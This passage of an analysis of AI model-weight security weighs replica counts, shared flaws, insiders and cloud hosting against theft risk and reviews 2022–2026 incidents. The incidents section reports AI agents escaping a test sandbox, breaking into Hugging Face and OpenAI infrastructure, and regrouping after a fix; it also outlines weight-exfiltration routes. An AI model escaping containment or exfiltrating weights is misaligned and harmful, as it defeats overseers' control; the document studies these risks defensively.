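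Price still favours running more agents. In Anthropic's experiment on weak models supervising stronger ones, an hour of agent work cost about $22.50 in compute. At that rate a company can afford agents that waste most of their time, as long as a few find something. The introduction to Naam's article also mentions OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The solution is widely attributed to a large swarm of agents. But mathematics suits swarms unusually well, because a proof needs no training cluster and other agents or a proof checker can quickly reject failed attempts. The solution is therefore better evidence that large numbers of agents can sometimes work together usefully than that a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can use the same swarm for machine learning.

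Trammell considers the ceiling barely studied and proposes a way to measure it. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and compare their progress over a fixed period. The period is fixed because a long project slows down anyway as the easy improvements run out. At some group size, the extra agents would mostly duplicate work. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how much larger the group could get before that happens.

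A laboratory could need many copies even if the ceiling is low. If steps that must happen in order hold research back, it will want its agents to think faster, and faster agents need more of each replica's bandwidth. Dean expects this shift towards speed in 2028, as the returns to extra agents diminish. On the illustrative rack, 30,000 agents at 60 tokens a second need 164 replicas, while 5,000 agents at 100 tokens a second need 167.

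## How the risk of theft depends on the number of copies

By the estimates above, a laboratory with 30,000 busy agents might need 150 copies of the model, with a range of 30 to 600. The model should be easier to steal when there are 150 copies than when there are 10, but how much easier depends on whether the copies would leak separately or all at once.

### Separate and shared failures

Suppose that each replica has its own small chance p of a breach over a year, independent of the others. Someone might misconfigure one server, for instance, while the rest stay sound. All n replicas then stay safe with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one breach is

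1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 0.1 percent, this comes to 1.0 percent for ten replicas and 13.9 percent for 150.

But replicas of one model usually run the same software on the same kind of chip behind the same login system, and a flaw in any of these could open all of them. Let q be the chance that an attacker finds and uses such a flaw during the year. The weights stay safe only if this doesn't happen and no replica fails by itself, so the risk becomes

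1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^n.

With q at 5 percent, the results are:

| Replicas | Risk if p = 0.1% | Risk if p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| 150 | 18.2% | 6.4% |
| 600 | 47.9% | 10.5% |

Cutting the number of replicas from 150 to 10 removes two-thirds of the risk of theft if each replica's separate risk (p) is 0.1 percent, but only a fifth if p is 0.01 percent. Separate failures become a bigger danger than the shared flaw at about 51 replicas in the first case and about 513 in the second. A laboratory with well-protected machines therefore gains more by looking for shared flaws than by cutting replicas. If p is 0.01 percent and the laboratory halves the risk from a shared flaw (q), it can keep all 150 replicas at a total risk of 4.0 percent, which is lower than the risk of running a single replica without that improvement.

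Nobody has measured p or q. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The report treats leaks separately, so the Meta and Mistral cases don't contradict this. Even if the record were complete, and five laboratories had gone four years without a theft, the yearly risk for each could still be as high as about 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The record is probably incomplete, since many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-priority state attacks they knew of had never become public.

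### Why different designs don't protect a secret

Safety engineers have long worried about shared failures. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, give the example of nuclear plants, where several parallel channels monitor the reactor and any of them can shut it down. Extra channels protect against a physical fault in one, but a design fault repeated in every channel can disable them all, so plants commonly use channels of different designs. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, argue that this kind of probabilistic reasoning about shared failures is valid for security too.

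The reactor is protected as long as one channel works, but the laboratory loses its weights as soon as one copy leaks. Different server designs would only give the attacker more flaws to look for. If three designs each have an independent 5 percent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is 14.3 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single design. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) makes the same objection to diversity in computer networks, and adds that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by people who know them less well.

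Diversity does help when the attacker has to get through every layer. For links between facilities, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers. If each device has an independent 5 percent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that both have one is 0.25 percent.

The number of copies can matter a lot even when they all share a flaw, because an attacker may be able to exploit it on only some of them. Schneier recalls that the Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system had different firewalls, antivirus programs and updates. If a flaw worked on only 1 percent of machines, an attacker would have about a 10 percent chance of breaking into at least one of ten replicas, and a 78 percent chance with 150 replicas.

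*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) describes the compromise of combining a uniform system with automated diversity as a sensible defence. Software can, for example, automatically vary how each machine arranges its memory, so that an attack written for one machine fails on most others. This works well against an outbreak, where the defender wants to save most of the machines. But a thief needs only one, so against theft the defence works less well the more replicas there are, unless failed attempts set off an alarm.

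### The least protected copy

The formula gives every copy the same p, but a thief will look for the least protected one. If one forgotten file with a 10 percent chance of theft is added to the 150 replicas with p at 0.01 percent, the total risk rises from 6.4 to 15.8 percent. If the laboratory then shut down 140 replicas but left the file in place, the risk would still be 14.6 percent.

Forgotten files of this kind are a realistic worry. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this would probably become less common. RAND's sample defences for SL2 allow untracked copies on internal servers if the company either regularly searches for copies that break its rules or has a mechanism to prevent them.

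### What grows with the internal workload

More internal research adds more than replicas. RAND doesn't sort its attack methods by what makes them grow, but its nine categories can be matched to the parts of a research workload:

| What grows | What it grows with | RAND's attack categories |
|---|---|---|
| Machines holding decrypted weights | Replicas | Physical access; nontrivial access to data (side channels) |
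| Buildings, links and operators | Sites | Physical access; nontrivial access to data (wiretaps); supply chain |
| People with access to the host machines | Staff | Human intelligence; compromised credentials |
| Software changes | Pace of research | Unauthorised code; supply chain; bypassed security (configuration errors) |
| Outbound data and usable outputs | Tokens | AI-specific attacks (distillation and extraction) |
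| Credentials and tools | Agents | Compromised credentials; AI-specific attacks (prompts that trigger code) |

The remaining category, undermining the access control system itself, barely depends on the size of the workload, because someone who breaks the encryption or the login system can probably open every copy, however many there are.

Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, report that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. A repair may bring a technician to the machine and take a used part out of the building, so these risks increase with each rack. Other weaknesses are present on every server but are largely shared. For example, each server has a small management processor that lets administrators control it remotely even when its operating system is down. Researchers have found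 flaws in such processors that give an attacker full remote access. Going from 10 servers to 150 of the same type adds more of these processors but no new kinds of flaw.

Side channels reveal data through things like a chip's power use or radio emissions. According to RAND, many experts think they are too slow to leak a full set of weights, but they could leak a key that decrypts the weights. If all the replicas use the same key, an attacker needs to get it from only one of them.

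Serving customers tends to spread a model across many sites. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding how weights are arranged in GPU memory, describes inference as high-risk because it has to run on rented chips, in shared data centres and in many regions. A withheld model doesn't need to be near customers, so its owner can keep all the replicas in one building if there is enough power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping weights in a small number of places, perhaps the data centre where the model was trained and a few others, so that inspectors could monitor all inference. This would limit the number of sites but not the number of replicas at each. Every additional site needs its own guards and operators, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can intercept traffic between sites.

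The same formula applies to staff. If each of 100 people with access has a 0.1 percent chance per year of stealing the weights or helping someone else do it, the total risk is 9.5 percent per year. With 20 people it is 2.0 percent. Under RAND's SL3, up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights under a strict output limit, and up to 50 could work directly with the weights on an isolated network. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights can't be secure unless access is cut to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

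A two-person rule can help more than cutting staff. Thiergart and colleagues want two people to authorise critical operations on the weights. Among the same 100 people, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 0.5 percent if they turn independently. The true figure is probably higher, because a spy agency that has recruited one employee may well use that person to find another.

Faster research means more software changes, and each change can introduce a flaw. Guo and Tomlinson note that AI companies often adopt new tools faster than anyone can develop security procedures for them. RAND's countermeasure is to keep a read-only reference copy of the security-relevant software, called a "gold image", and frequently check every copy in use against it. Thiergart and colleagues separate the fast-changing code from the weights. In their draft, agents' experiments run outside the enclaves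 that hold the weights, and all code must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it runs inside them.

Guo, Tomlinson and Thiergart all regard AI agents as a new kind of insider. But if 30,000 agents run the same model, a malicious text that takes over one will probably work on many of the others, so they are not 30,000 independent insiders. More agents still read more text, which makes it more likely that one of them comes across an attack. Exposure through outbound data and stolen outputs depends on how many tokens the agents produce, not on the number of replicas.

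### Research that needs the weights themselves

A customer only needs to send and receive text, but some AI research needs much more access to the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, and interpretability research examines the calculations inside the model. RAND notes that much of the popular software for interpretability and debugging gives users full access to the weights, which breaks RAND's SL3 rules.

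RAND suggests ways to do this work more safely. For fine-tuning, researchers could use a narrow interface with two functions, one that runs data forward through the model and one that sends corrections back. The security team would have to check each function, because even harmless-looking code can leak the weights. For example, a function that returns a single weight reveals the whole model if someone calls it often enough. Researchers who need more freedom could run any code they like under an output limit or in a sealed room.

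Automating the research makes the weights harder to protect. An agent that only writes code for small experiments can use the strongest model through a text interface, as a customer would. If agents also study or improve the strongest model, someone has to review their code before it gets access to the weights, and the agents may write code much faster than people can review it.

Fine-tuning can produce more copies than inference does. If a laboratory runs 20 fine-tuning experiments a week on its strongest model, and each saves a complete set of weights, it will have over 1,000 more stored copies after a year unless it deletes them. A limit on running replicas would not restrict these stored copies, but the laboratory could avoid most of them by saving only the changes to the weights.

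### The case for a large fleet in one building

These points suggest that the number of copies may be the wrong thing to limit. Schneier quotes Mark Twain's advice to put all your eggs in one basket and guard the basket. For a withheld model, this would mean keeping many copies in one building and letting few people near them.

Theft can be less likely from such a fleet of 150 replicas, which 20 people can access, than from five copies that 100 researchers handle. If q is 5 percent, p is 0.01 percent, and the risk from each person is 0.1 percent, with no two-person rule, the total risk is 8.3 percent for the fleet and 14.1 percent for the five copies. At these rates, one more person adds as much risk as ten more replicas. If p is 0.1 percent instead, the fleet is riskier, at 19.9 percent compared with 14.5 percent for the five copies. The argument for the fleet therefore depends on protecting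 each machine very well.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that devices built to keep weights under hardware-enforced protection would greatly reduce the attack surface. That should lower p, the probability of theft, for each replica, but all the replicas would then depend on the same kind of device, and a flaw in it would affect every one of them.

Heavy guarding has its own risks, because security staff are insiders too. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article about US nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001, warns that adding security forces can increase the danger they were meant to reduce. A laboratory that hires 80 more people to watch its fleet and gives them all access to the machines loses the advantage it had in the comparison.

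A single building is also easier to sabotage. Thiergart expects rival states to have much stronger reasons for sabotage once AI does much of the AI research, because a laboratory that loses days or weeks at that point might never catch up. A second site would let research continue after an attack on the first, so a laboratory may accept the added risk of theft.

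## Company sites and partner clouds as places to run the model

Putting a large fleet in one well-guarded building is simplest for a company that owns its buildings. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all of their computing power, so most of the people who maintain their machines work for other companies. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and, by the end of June, had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

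### Where the chips are

Most of Anthropic's capacities in the table below come from its May 2026 announcement, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. The minimum it owes Microsoft comes from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). OpenAI's figures are rougher because the company has no public filing of its own, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026). Its dollar amounts are from the investment firm Bernstein, as reported in 杨's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (2026). Its capacities come from DIGITIMES, Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026), and Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026).

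| Developer | Host | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts | Nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Google, with the chip designer Broadcom | 5 gigawatts | From 2027 |
| Anthropic | SpaceX (the Colossus 1 site) | Over 300 megawatts | From May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | No dates given |
| OpenAI | Oracle | 4.5 gigawatts, about $300 billion | Agreed in July 2025 |
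| OpenAI | Microsoft | About $250 billion | Usually five to eight years |
| OpenAI | Amazon | About $138 billion | Usually five to eight years |
| OpenAI | TensorWave | 457 megawatts | Six years |
| OpenAI | SB Energy (Ohio) | 10 gigawatts | First 800 megawatts in 2028 |

Google and Meta mostly use machines they own. Dean estimated that at the end of 2024 each used about 30 percent of its AI chips to develop advanced AI, while most of the rest ran recommendation systems. Either company could probably run a withheld model without renting machines. But Google's data centres have outside tenants, and Meta also buys computing capacity from other companies, under contracts that AIStockWire puts at $65.2 billion.

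None of these figures shows where a company runs its own research agents. Anthropic described Colossus 1 as capacity for its paying subscribers. In April 2026 it reported using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, and called Amazon its primary training provider. A new Anthropic model therefore probably first exists in Amazon's data centres, before anyone decides whether to withhold it. When OpenAI announced its own Amazon deal, the head of Amazon's cloud business spoke only of OpenAI's "vast AI workloads".

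A single host could run the company's whole internal workload. The illustrative fleet of 150 racks, enough for 30,000 busy agents, would draw about 20 megawatts, which is 2 percent of the capacity Amazon is due to provide by the end of 2026, or 7 percent of Colossus 1's. Even 600 racks would need 8 percent of the Amazon capacity. Older chips make this harder. TechInformed reports that Colossus 1 mixes H100, H200 and GB200 chips. At the benchmark rate for the H200, 30,000 agents would occupy about 21,000 chips, a tenth of the site, even with DeepSeek's comparatively small model.

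### Three places to load the weights

Loading a replica takes much the same steps anywhere. The company keeps the weights as an encrypted file. A host, meaning the server that controls a group of chips, proves its identity to a key service and receives the key. It then decrypts the file and loads the weights onto its chips. From then on, anyone with full control of the host may be able to read them. In a typical setup, the three possible locations differ as follows:

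| | Building where the model was trained | Second site under company control | Partner's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who administers the hosts | Whoever did so during training | The developer, with a landlord's technicians in the building | The provider, with the developer's software on top |
| How the weights arrive | Over the internal network | Encrypted, by a dedicated link or on drives | Encrypted, over a link to the provider's network |
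| Where hosts decrypt them | On machines that already held them | On machines new to the weights | On the provider's machines |
| What the company must secure | One type of chip, with training and serving software | The same again, if it buys the same chips | Another stack for each provider and type of chip |
| Idle training chips | Can run agents between training runs | Can't help unless the company also loads the weights there | Can't help unless the company also loads the weights there |

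Running the model in the building where it was trained creates the fewest new ways to steal the weights, because the weights and the people who could steal them are already there. But inference requires more communication with the outside than training does. A training run needs little outside contact once its data has arrived, whereas thousands of agents send requests and receive answers all day.

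The agents also compete with training for chips. A large training run can occupy a whole cluster for weeks, and the agents get what is left. A company could permanently reserve chips for them. The 150 racks hold 10,800 chips, and taking those from a cluster of 100,000 would make a training run about 12 percent longer, if training speed depends only on the number of chips. A company in a race may be reluctant to accept that delay for the sake of security.

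A second site avoids this conflict, but the company has to move the weights there. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second could move a 5-terabyte model in under seven minutes. RAND's suggested cap for SL4 would allow only 250 gigabytes a year, so the company would need an exception for this link, and a thief who got control of the link could use the exception too. Sending the weights by courier on encrypted drives would avoid this problem, and would take only 52 trips a year even if researchers wanted a new version every week.

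The developer's control over such a site depends on the lease. SB Energy will own and operate OpenAI's Ohio campus, where OpenAI expects 2,500 long-term maintenance jobs. Anthropic has a comparable plan called Anthropic Direct. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), outside partners will provide the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, while Anthropic pays $125.2 billion in rent over five years. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether the partners' staff could log in to the hosts or only replace broken parts, which matters more for the risk of theft than who holds the lease.

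When a developer runs its model on a partner's cloud, it can keep the decryption key on its own premises, but the weights are still exposed because the provider's machine must hold them in decrypted form to use them. Confidential computing aims to prevent this exposure by using hardware to hide data from the machine's operator. The provider also runs the management network through which its staff repair and restart servers. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* lists management networks among the routes attackers could use to move weights out, along with the main network and covert channels.

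Using several clouds means protecting more kinds of software and chips. Anthropic has built what it calls an orchestration layer, which assigns each workload to whichever of Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips suits it best. Each chip family has its own drivers, firmware and compilers. If each of these software stacks carried an independent 5 percent risk of compromise a year, a model that ran on all four would face an annual risk of 18.5 percent. Running the withheld model on only one family would avoid this increase and leave the other three available to serve customers.

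For Anthropic, the first and third columns of the table may well describe the same buildings. If Amazon hosts the training run, Amazon's staff are already part of the risk, and running agents there adds no new provider, but moving them to Google or SpaceX would add one. The number of companies whose machines have held the weights is therefore a better guide to this risk than whether the developer uses a cloud.

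### Why research spreads to rented chips

Without outside pressure, a company would probably let the work spread across sites, because internal demand is uneven. Some of OpenAI's researchers use more than ten times as much inference as the median, and many agents sit idle until their users return. A secured site large enough for peak demand would be partly unused at other times, while one sized for average demand would make researchers wait during busy periods, even though chips elsewhere could take the overflow.

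The company may already have committed to pay for those other chips. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Leaving a cloud rack idle therefore saves almost nothing, and a security rule that keeps the strongest model off it looks wasteful. Customer demand also varies. In April Anthropic said that growth had hurt reliability, especially at peak hours, which suggests that some chips have spare capacity at quieter times. Research agents could use that capacity, but the withheld model would then run on the same machines as a service open to the public.

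Shortages have the same effect. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it had to release the model in stages because it had run out of chips. Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure* describes how OpenAI then renegotiated its contract with Microsoft, once its only cloud provider, so that it could buy capacity wherever it found any. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. It paid significantly more for this than for comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, and the expense helped turn the second quarter's profit into a loss.

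Short contracts make security harder. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end them on 90 days' notice, the first from January 2027 and the second from March. IAPS argues that building security into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, but few companies would rebuild a site they might have to leave within three months. OpenAI is better placed because its partnership with Oracle gives it a say in how the facilities are designed.

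A laboratory might also run agents on another type of machine to make them faster. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI has bought 750 megawatts of capacity from Cerebras, which makes unusually large chips. OpenAI says that these systems generate long outputs faster, and mentions AI agents as one use. Its plan to match each workload to the most suitable system makes commercial sense, but doing this with a withheld model would add another stack from which the weights could leak.

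A firm limit on where the strongest model may run would counter all this, but it has to apply to the software that assigns the work as well as to the staff. A scheduler that can send any job to any free chip will eventually send the withheld model to a site that nobody has prepared for it.

### Are cloud providers better guards?

A laboratory that took over running its own hosts now might well guard them worse than a large cloud provider would. The large providers defend many thousands of customers, including banks and government agencies, and can spread the cost of specialist teams for firmware, networks and insider threats over all of them. A laboratory has to build such teams in a few years. The providers also have long experience of restricting their own engineers, for example with permissions that expire and logs that an engineer can't erase.

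Some providers also have a strong financial reason to protect their tenant, because they own part of it and would lose a lot of money if a theft destroyed its lead. Google holds about 14 percent of Anthropic, and estimates of Amazon's stake are in the mid-to-high teens (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). At Anthropic's valuation in June 2026, each stake was worth at least about $135 billion.

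Yet the same companies compete with Anthropic. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that they might put their own computing needs first and learn things about its business that help them compete. That warning was about commercial information rather than model weights. A provider caught stealing a tenant's weights would ruin its cloud business, so the more likely danger is that a foreign state recruits one of the provider's engineers. The developer usually can't vet these engineers and may not know how many can access its hosts.

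At the earlier rate of 0.1 percent per person, 20 of the developer's own staff create a total yearly risk of 2.0 percent. Adding three clouds, each with 15 engineers who can reach the hosts, would raise the total to 6.3 percent. If the clouds' controls cut the risk from each of their engineers to 0.01 percent, the total would be 2.4 percent. The dispute is therefore largely about how well those controls work against a patient and well-funded recruiter, and outsiders have no good measurement of that.

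IAPS, which drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, concluded that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. It says the most urgent weaknesses to fix include those for which several vendors and providers share responsibility, and it expects private firms to underinvest because they don't bear all the losses from a breach. These problems affect a company's leased site as much as a cloud, since both depend on outside suppliers. Against criminals and routine intrusions, a big provider's experience probably reduces risk more than its extra staff adds to it. The case for clouds is weakened most at SL5, where the threat is a state's top-priority operation, because every additional employer gives the state's recruiters another pool of people to try.

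### What companies promise for models they don't release

Most leading developers have published safety policies that tie security to what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them as they stood in December 2025. Eleven include measures to protect weights, and eight set conditions for halting development.

OpenAI's policy covers models even if they are withheld from the public. A model that reaches the "High" level of capability needs suitable security controls while it is still in development, although safeguards against misuse are required only before release. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must have safeguards during development whether or not it plans to release the model.

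The policies differ in which abilities they cover. Six of the twelve, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon, cover automated AI research. Meta's instead covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A Meta model that was excellent at AI research but no help with such attacks or weapons might never reach a threshold, even though a rival laboratory would badly want its weights.

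Anthropic may soon have to apply its own rule on automated research. Rijo reports that the company warned in its amended prospectus of November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Since that progress happens inside the laboratory, heavy internal use could trigger stricter safety rules before any customer has access to the model.

These policies began as voluntary promises. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and comply with it, which makes the promises harder to drop quietly. But the duty falls on the developer, and the engineers at the hosting company don't work for the developer. Amazon's policy applies to Amazon's frontier models, so it doesn't cover a Claude model that Anthropic runs on Amazon's chips. Anthropic has to secure Amazon's cooperation by contract, and most of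 the terms aren't public.

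## What security incidents show about the way in

Safety policies and contracts set out how companies plan to protect their models. Seven known security failures between 2022 and 2026 give some idea of how people, and in one case AI agents, got past such protection. As far as anyone has reported, no company lost its model weights in any of them.

| When | Company | Way in | What the intruder reached or the leak exposed |
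|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Google | An engineer's own access | Over 2,000 pages on chips and data-centre systems |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | The staff messaging system | Employees' discussions of AI designs |
| May 2025 | xAI | A key that an employee leaked | Use of private models for SpaceX and Tesla |
| July 2025 | xAI | A key that a government employee published by mistake | Use of at least 52 private models |
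| April 2026 | Anthropic | A contractor's access, plus leaked information | Use of the withheld model Mythos Preview |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | The company's own agents, through connected software and credentials | Internal research infrastructure |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Forum software and a fault in the login system | Employee login tokens and internal code |

### Stolen designs and code

The theft at Google took little technical skill. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than two thousand confidential pages from Google's network to a personal cloud account over about eleven months. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training and running large models. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. In August the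 judge threw out the espionage charges but upheld the conviction for stealing trade secrets, calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding was sentenced to one day short of a year in prison (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

A trained spy with the same access would presumably do better. But two thousand pages of plain text take up roughly 10 megabytes, or two millionths of a 5-terabyte set of weights. The case shows that an employee can smuggle out designs unnoticed for months, but smuggling out a model is much harder.

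A hacker got into OpenAI's messaging system in early 2023. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reports that the hacker took design details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI.

In July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron AI, a security start-up, reached OpenAI's code with permission under the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. 第一财经's *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026) reports that they started with OpenAI's public user forum, which runs on another company's software. An older Claude model had failed to produce a working attack on it, but Claude Opus 5, released that same evening, produced one by the next day. On the forum's server the researchers found login tokens, some of them belonging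 to OpenAI employees. Because of an error in OpenAI's login system, these tokens also worked for internal services, and the researchers reached the company's main code repository through one employee's account.

The repository holds much of the code behind OpenAI's algorithms, but no weights. The researchers got in through a weakness in a discussion forum, read some files, submitted one code change to prove that they could, and stopped. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* that OpenAI released a fix within 14 hours of hearing from them, and dates the events to June instead of July. If July is right, the break-in came days after OpenAI had started to harden its research systems because of its own agents.

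The break-in took less than 72 hours, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. Three people working for three days is less effort than RAND assumes for a single professional opportunist, the second-weakest of its five classes of attacker. RAND drew up those classes in 2024, when an opportunist could not yet get this much help from a model, so its staffing and cost figures probably understate what the weaker classes can do now. Nobody tested whether the same employee account could have led to the weights. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company temporarily moved about a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work to address the problem.

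### Using a withheld model without holding its weights

Both xAI leaks involved API keys, secret strings that let a program send requests to a model. Krebs on Security reported in May 2025 that an xAI employee had leaked a key to private models for SpaceX and Tesla. Two months later Marko Elez, who worked for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, accidentally published another key on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tom's Guide's *A leaked xAI security key could put your data at risk* reports that this key gave access to at least 52 models, including the latest version of Grok. The key disappeared from GitHub soon after Elez received a warning, but CPO Magazine's *Controversial DOGE Employee Inadvertently Published API Key* reports that xAI had not revoked it by the next day, so anyone who had copied it could still use it.

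The clearest reported case of outsiders using a withheld model came in April 2026. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected testers because of its hacking abilities. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), members of a private online forum got access on the day Anthropic announced the model and used it regularly afterwards, though not for hacking. They supported their account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed where the model was from information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group still had access more than two weeks after the announcement.

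Anthropic told The Next Web that it had no evidence the breach affected anything beyond the contractor's environment. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the breach may also have exposed other unreleased Anthropic models.

This route would not have worked against a model that only employees may use, because such a model would need no environment for outside testers. But contractors work inside laboratories too, and their accounts may give them access to internal models. Someone with such an account could also use it to distill the model.

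### OpenAI's own agents

In July 2026, AI agents escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in at Hugging Face mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so the main intruder was a withheld model already running inside the laboratory.

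OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed or failed to act on signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) describes an outage in early July that led staff to discover agents had compromised an internal software service. Staff believed they had fixed the problem and resumed training, but two days later the agents had found another way to coordinate.

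The clean-up offers rare evidence of how well a laboratory keeps track of its copies. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the decisive alert to July 19. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with this family of research models was shut down and the weights locked. But on July 29 they found another checkpoint (a version of the weights saved during training) still handling a little traffic, and shut it down. OpenAI also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from the places where researchers had kept them, and began replacing the encryption keys.

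A company searching for every copy of a model it considered dangerous missed one for six days. It might have been easier to completely shut down 150 identical replicas under one scheduler than a few checkpoints left over from different experiments. The incident supports RAND's concern about untracked duplicates more than it supports a limit on how many replicas a laboratory runs.

### What the pause did to research

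On July 20 OpenAI shut down the service that provides isolated computing environments for training, and later restored it with much tighter restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it tested its defences and extended its monitoring. Other research continued. Some of the interrupted work resumed under the new controls, and some remained paused. From July 20 to August 6, OpenAI used most of the chips assigned to reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models to test the new safety and security measures.

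OpenAI then confined Astra to better-protected environments on August 7, when early evidence suggested that the model might have reached the critical level of hacking ability under the company's safety policy. OpenAI reports that in the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class work fell by a further 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline.

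These percentages are enough to work out how the chips were divided. If Astra-class work had 100 chips before the restriction, it lost 59 of them, and other models gained about 50. That gain was a 17.2 percent increase, so the other models must have started with about 293. Astra's share therefore fell from about 25 percent to 11 percent, while the total fell by only about 2 percent.

The restriction thus left few chips idle. But researchers postponed some Astra experiments and ran others on another model, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how much less they learned as a result. The numbers cover a single week of reinforcement learning work, and Astra's allocation had already dropped before that week began. They also leave out the researchers' coding agents. If those agents had to switch to a weaker model, the research might have slowed considerably even with all the chips busy.

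This is still useful evidence for a company considering confining its strongest model to a small, well-guarded site. OpenAI researchers found other uses for most of the affected chips within a week, which weakens the common objection that expensive chips elsewhere would sit unused.

### Would fewer copies have prevented the incidents?

Running 10 replicas instead of 150 would probably not have kept Ding from Google's chip designs or stopped a hacker from reading discussions in OpenAI's messaging system. It probably would not have protected Mythos or the xAI models either, because a single replica can answer an intruder's requests. In the incidents where the route is publicly known, it was an insider's access, a credential in the wrong hands or connected software. Labs tend to have more of all three as they add staff and agents.

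Other reports fit the same pattern. Hackread reported that OpenAI had to replace its Mac software certificates in April 2026 after downloading a compromised version of a common software package. It also reported a flaw in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that let attackers steal GitHub access tokens.

But these cases are weak evidence about the theft of weights, because nobody in them is known to have stolen any. A thief who wants a design document or a few answers from a model has no reason to look for a spare copy of the weights. The leaks at Meta and Mistral, the two that RAND counted, are more relevant. Meta had given its model to outside researchers and Mistral had given one to an early customer, and both leaks came from those copies. A rule against sending copies outside the company would have prevented both leaks, but a limit on replicas inside the company would not have.

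Seven incidents are also very few. None of them depended on a surplus copy, but even if they were a random sample of all break-ins at AI companies, the true share of break-ins that depend on one could be as high as 35 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

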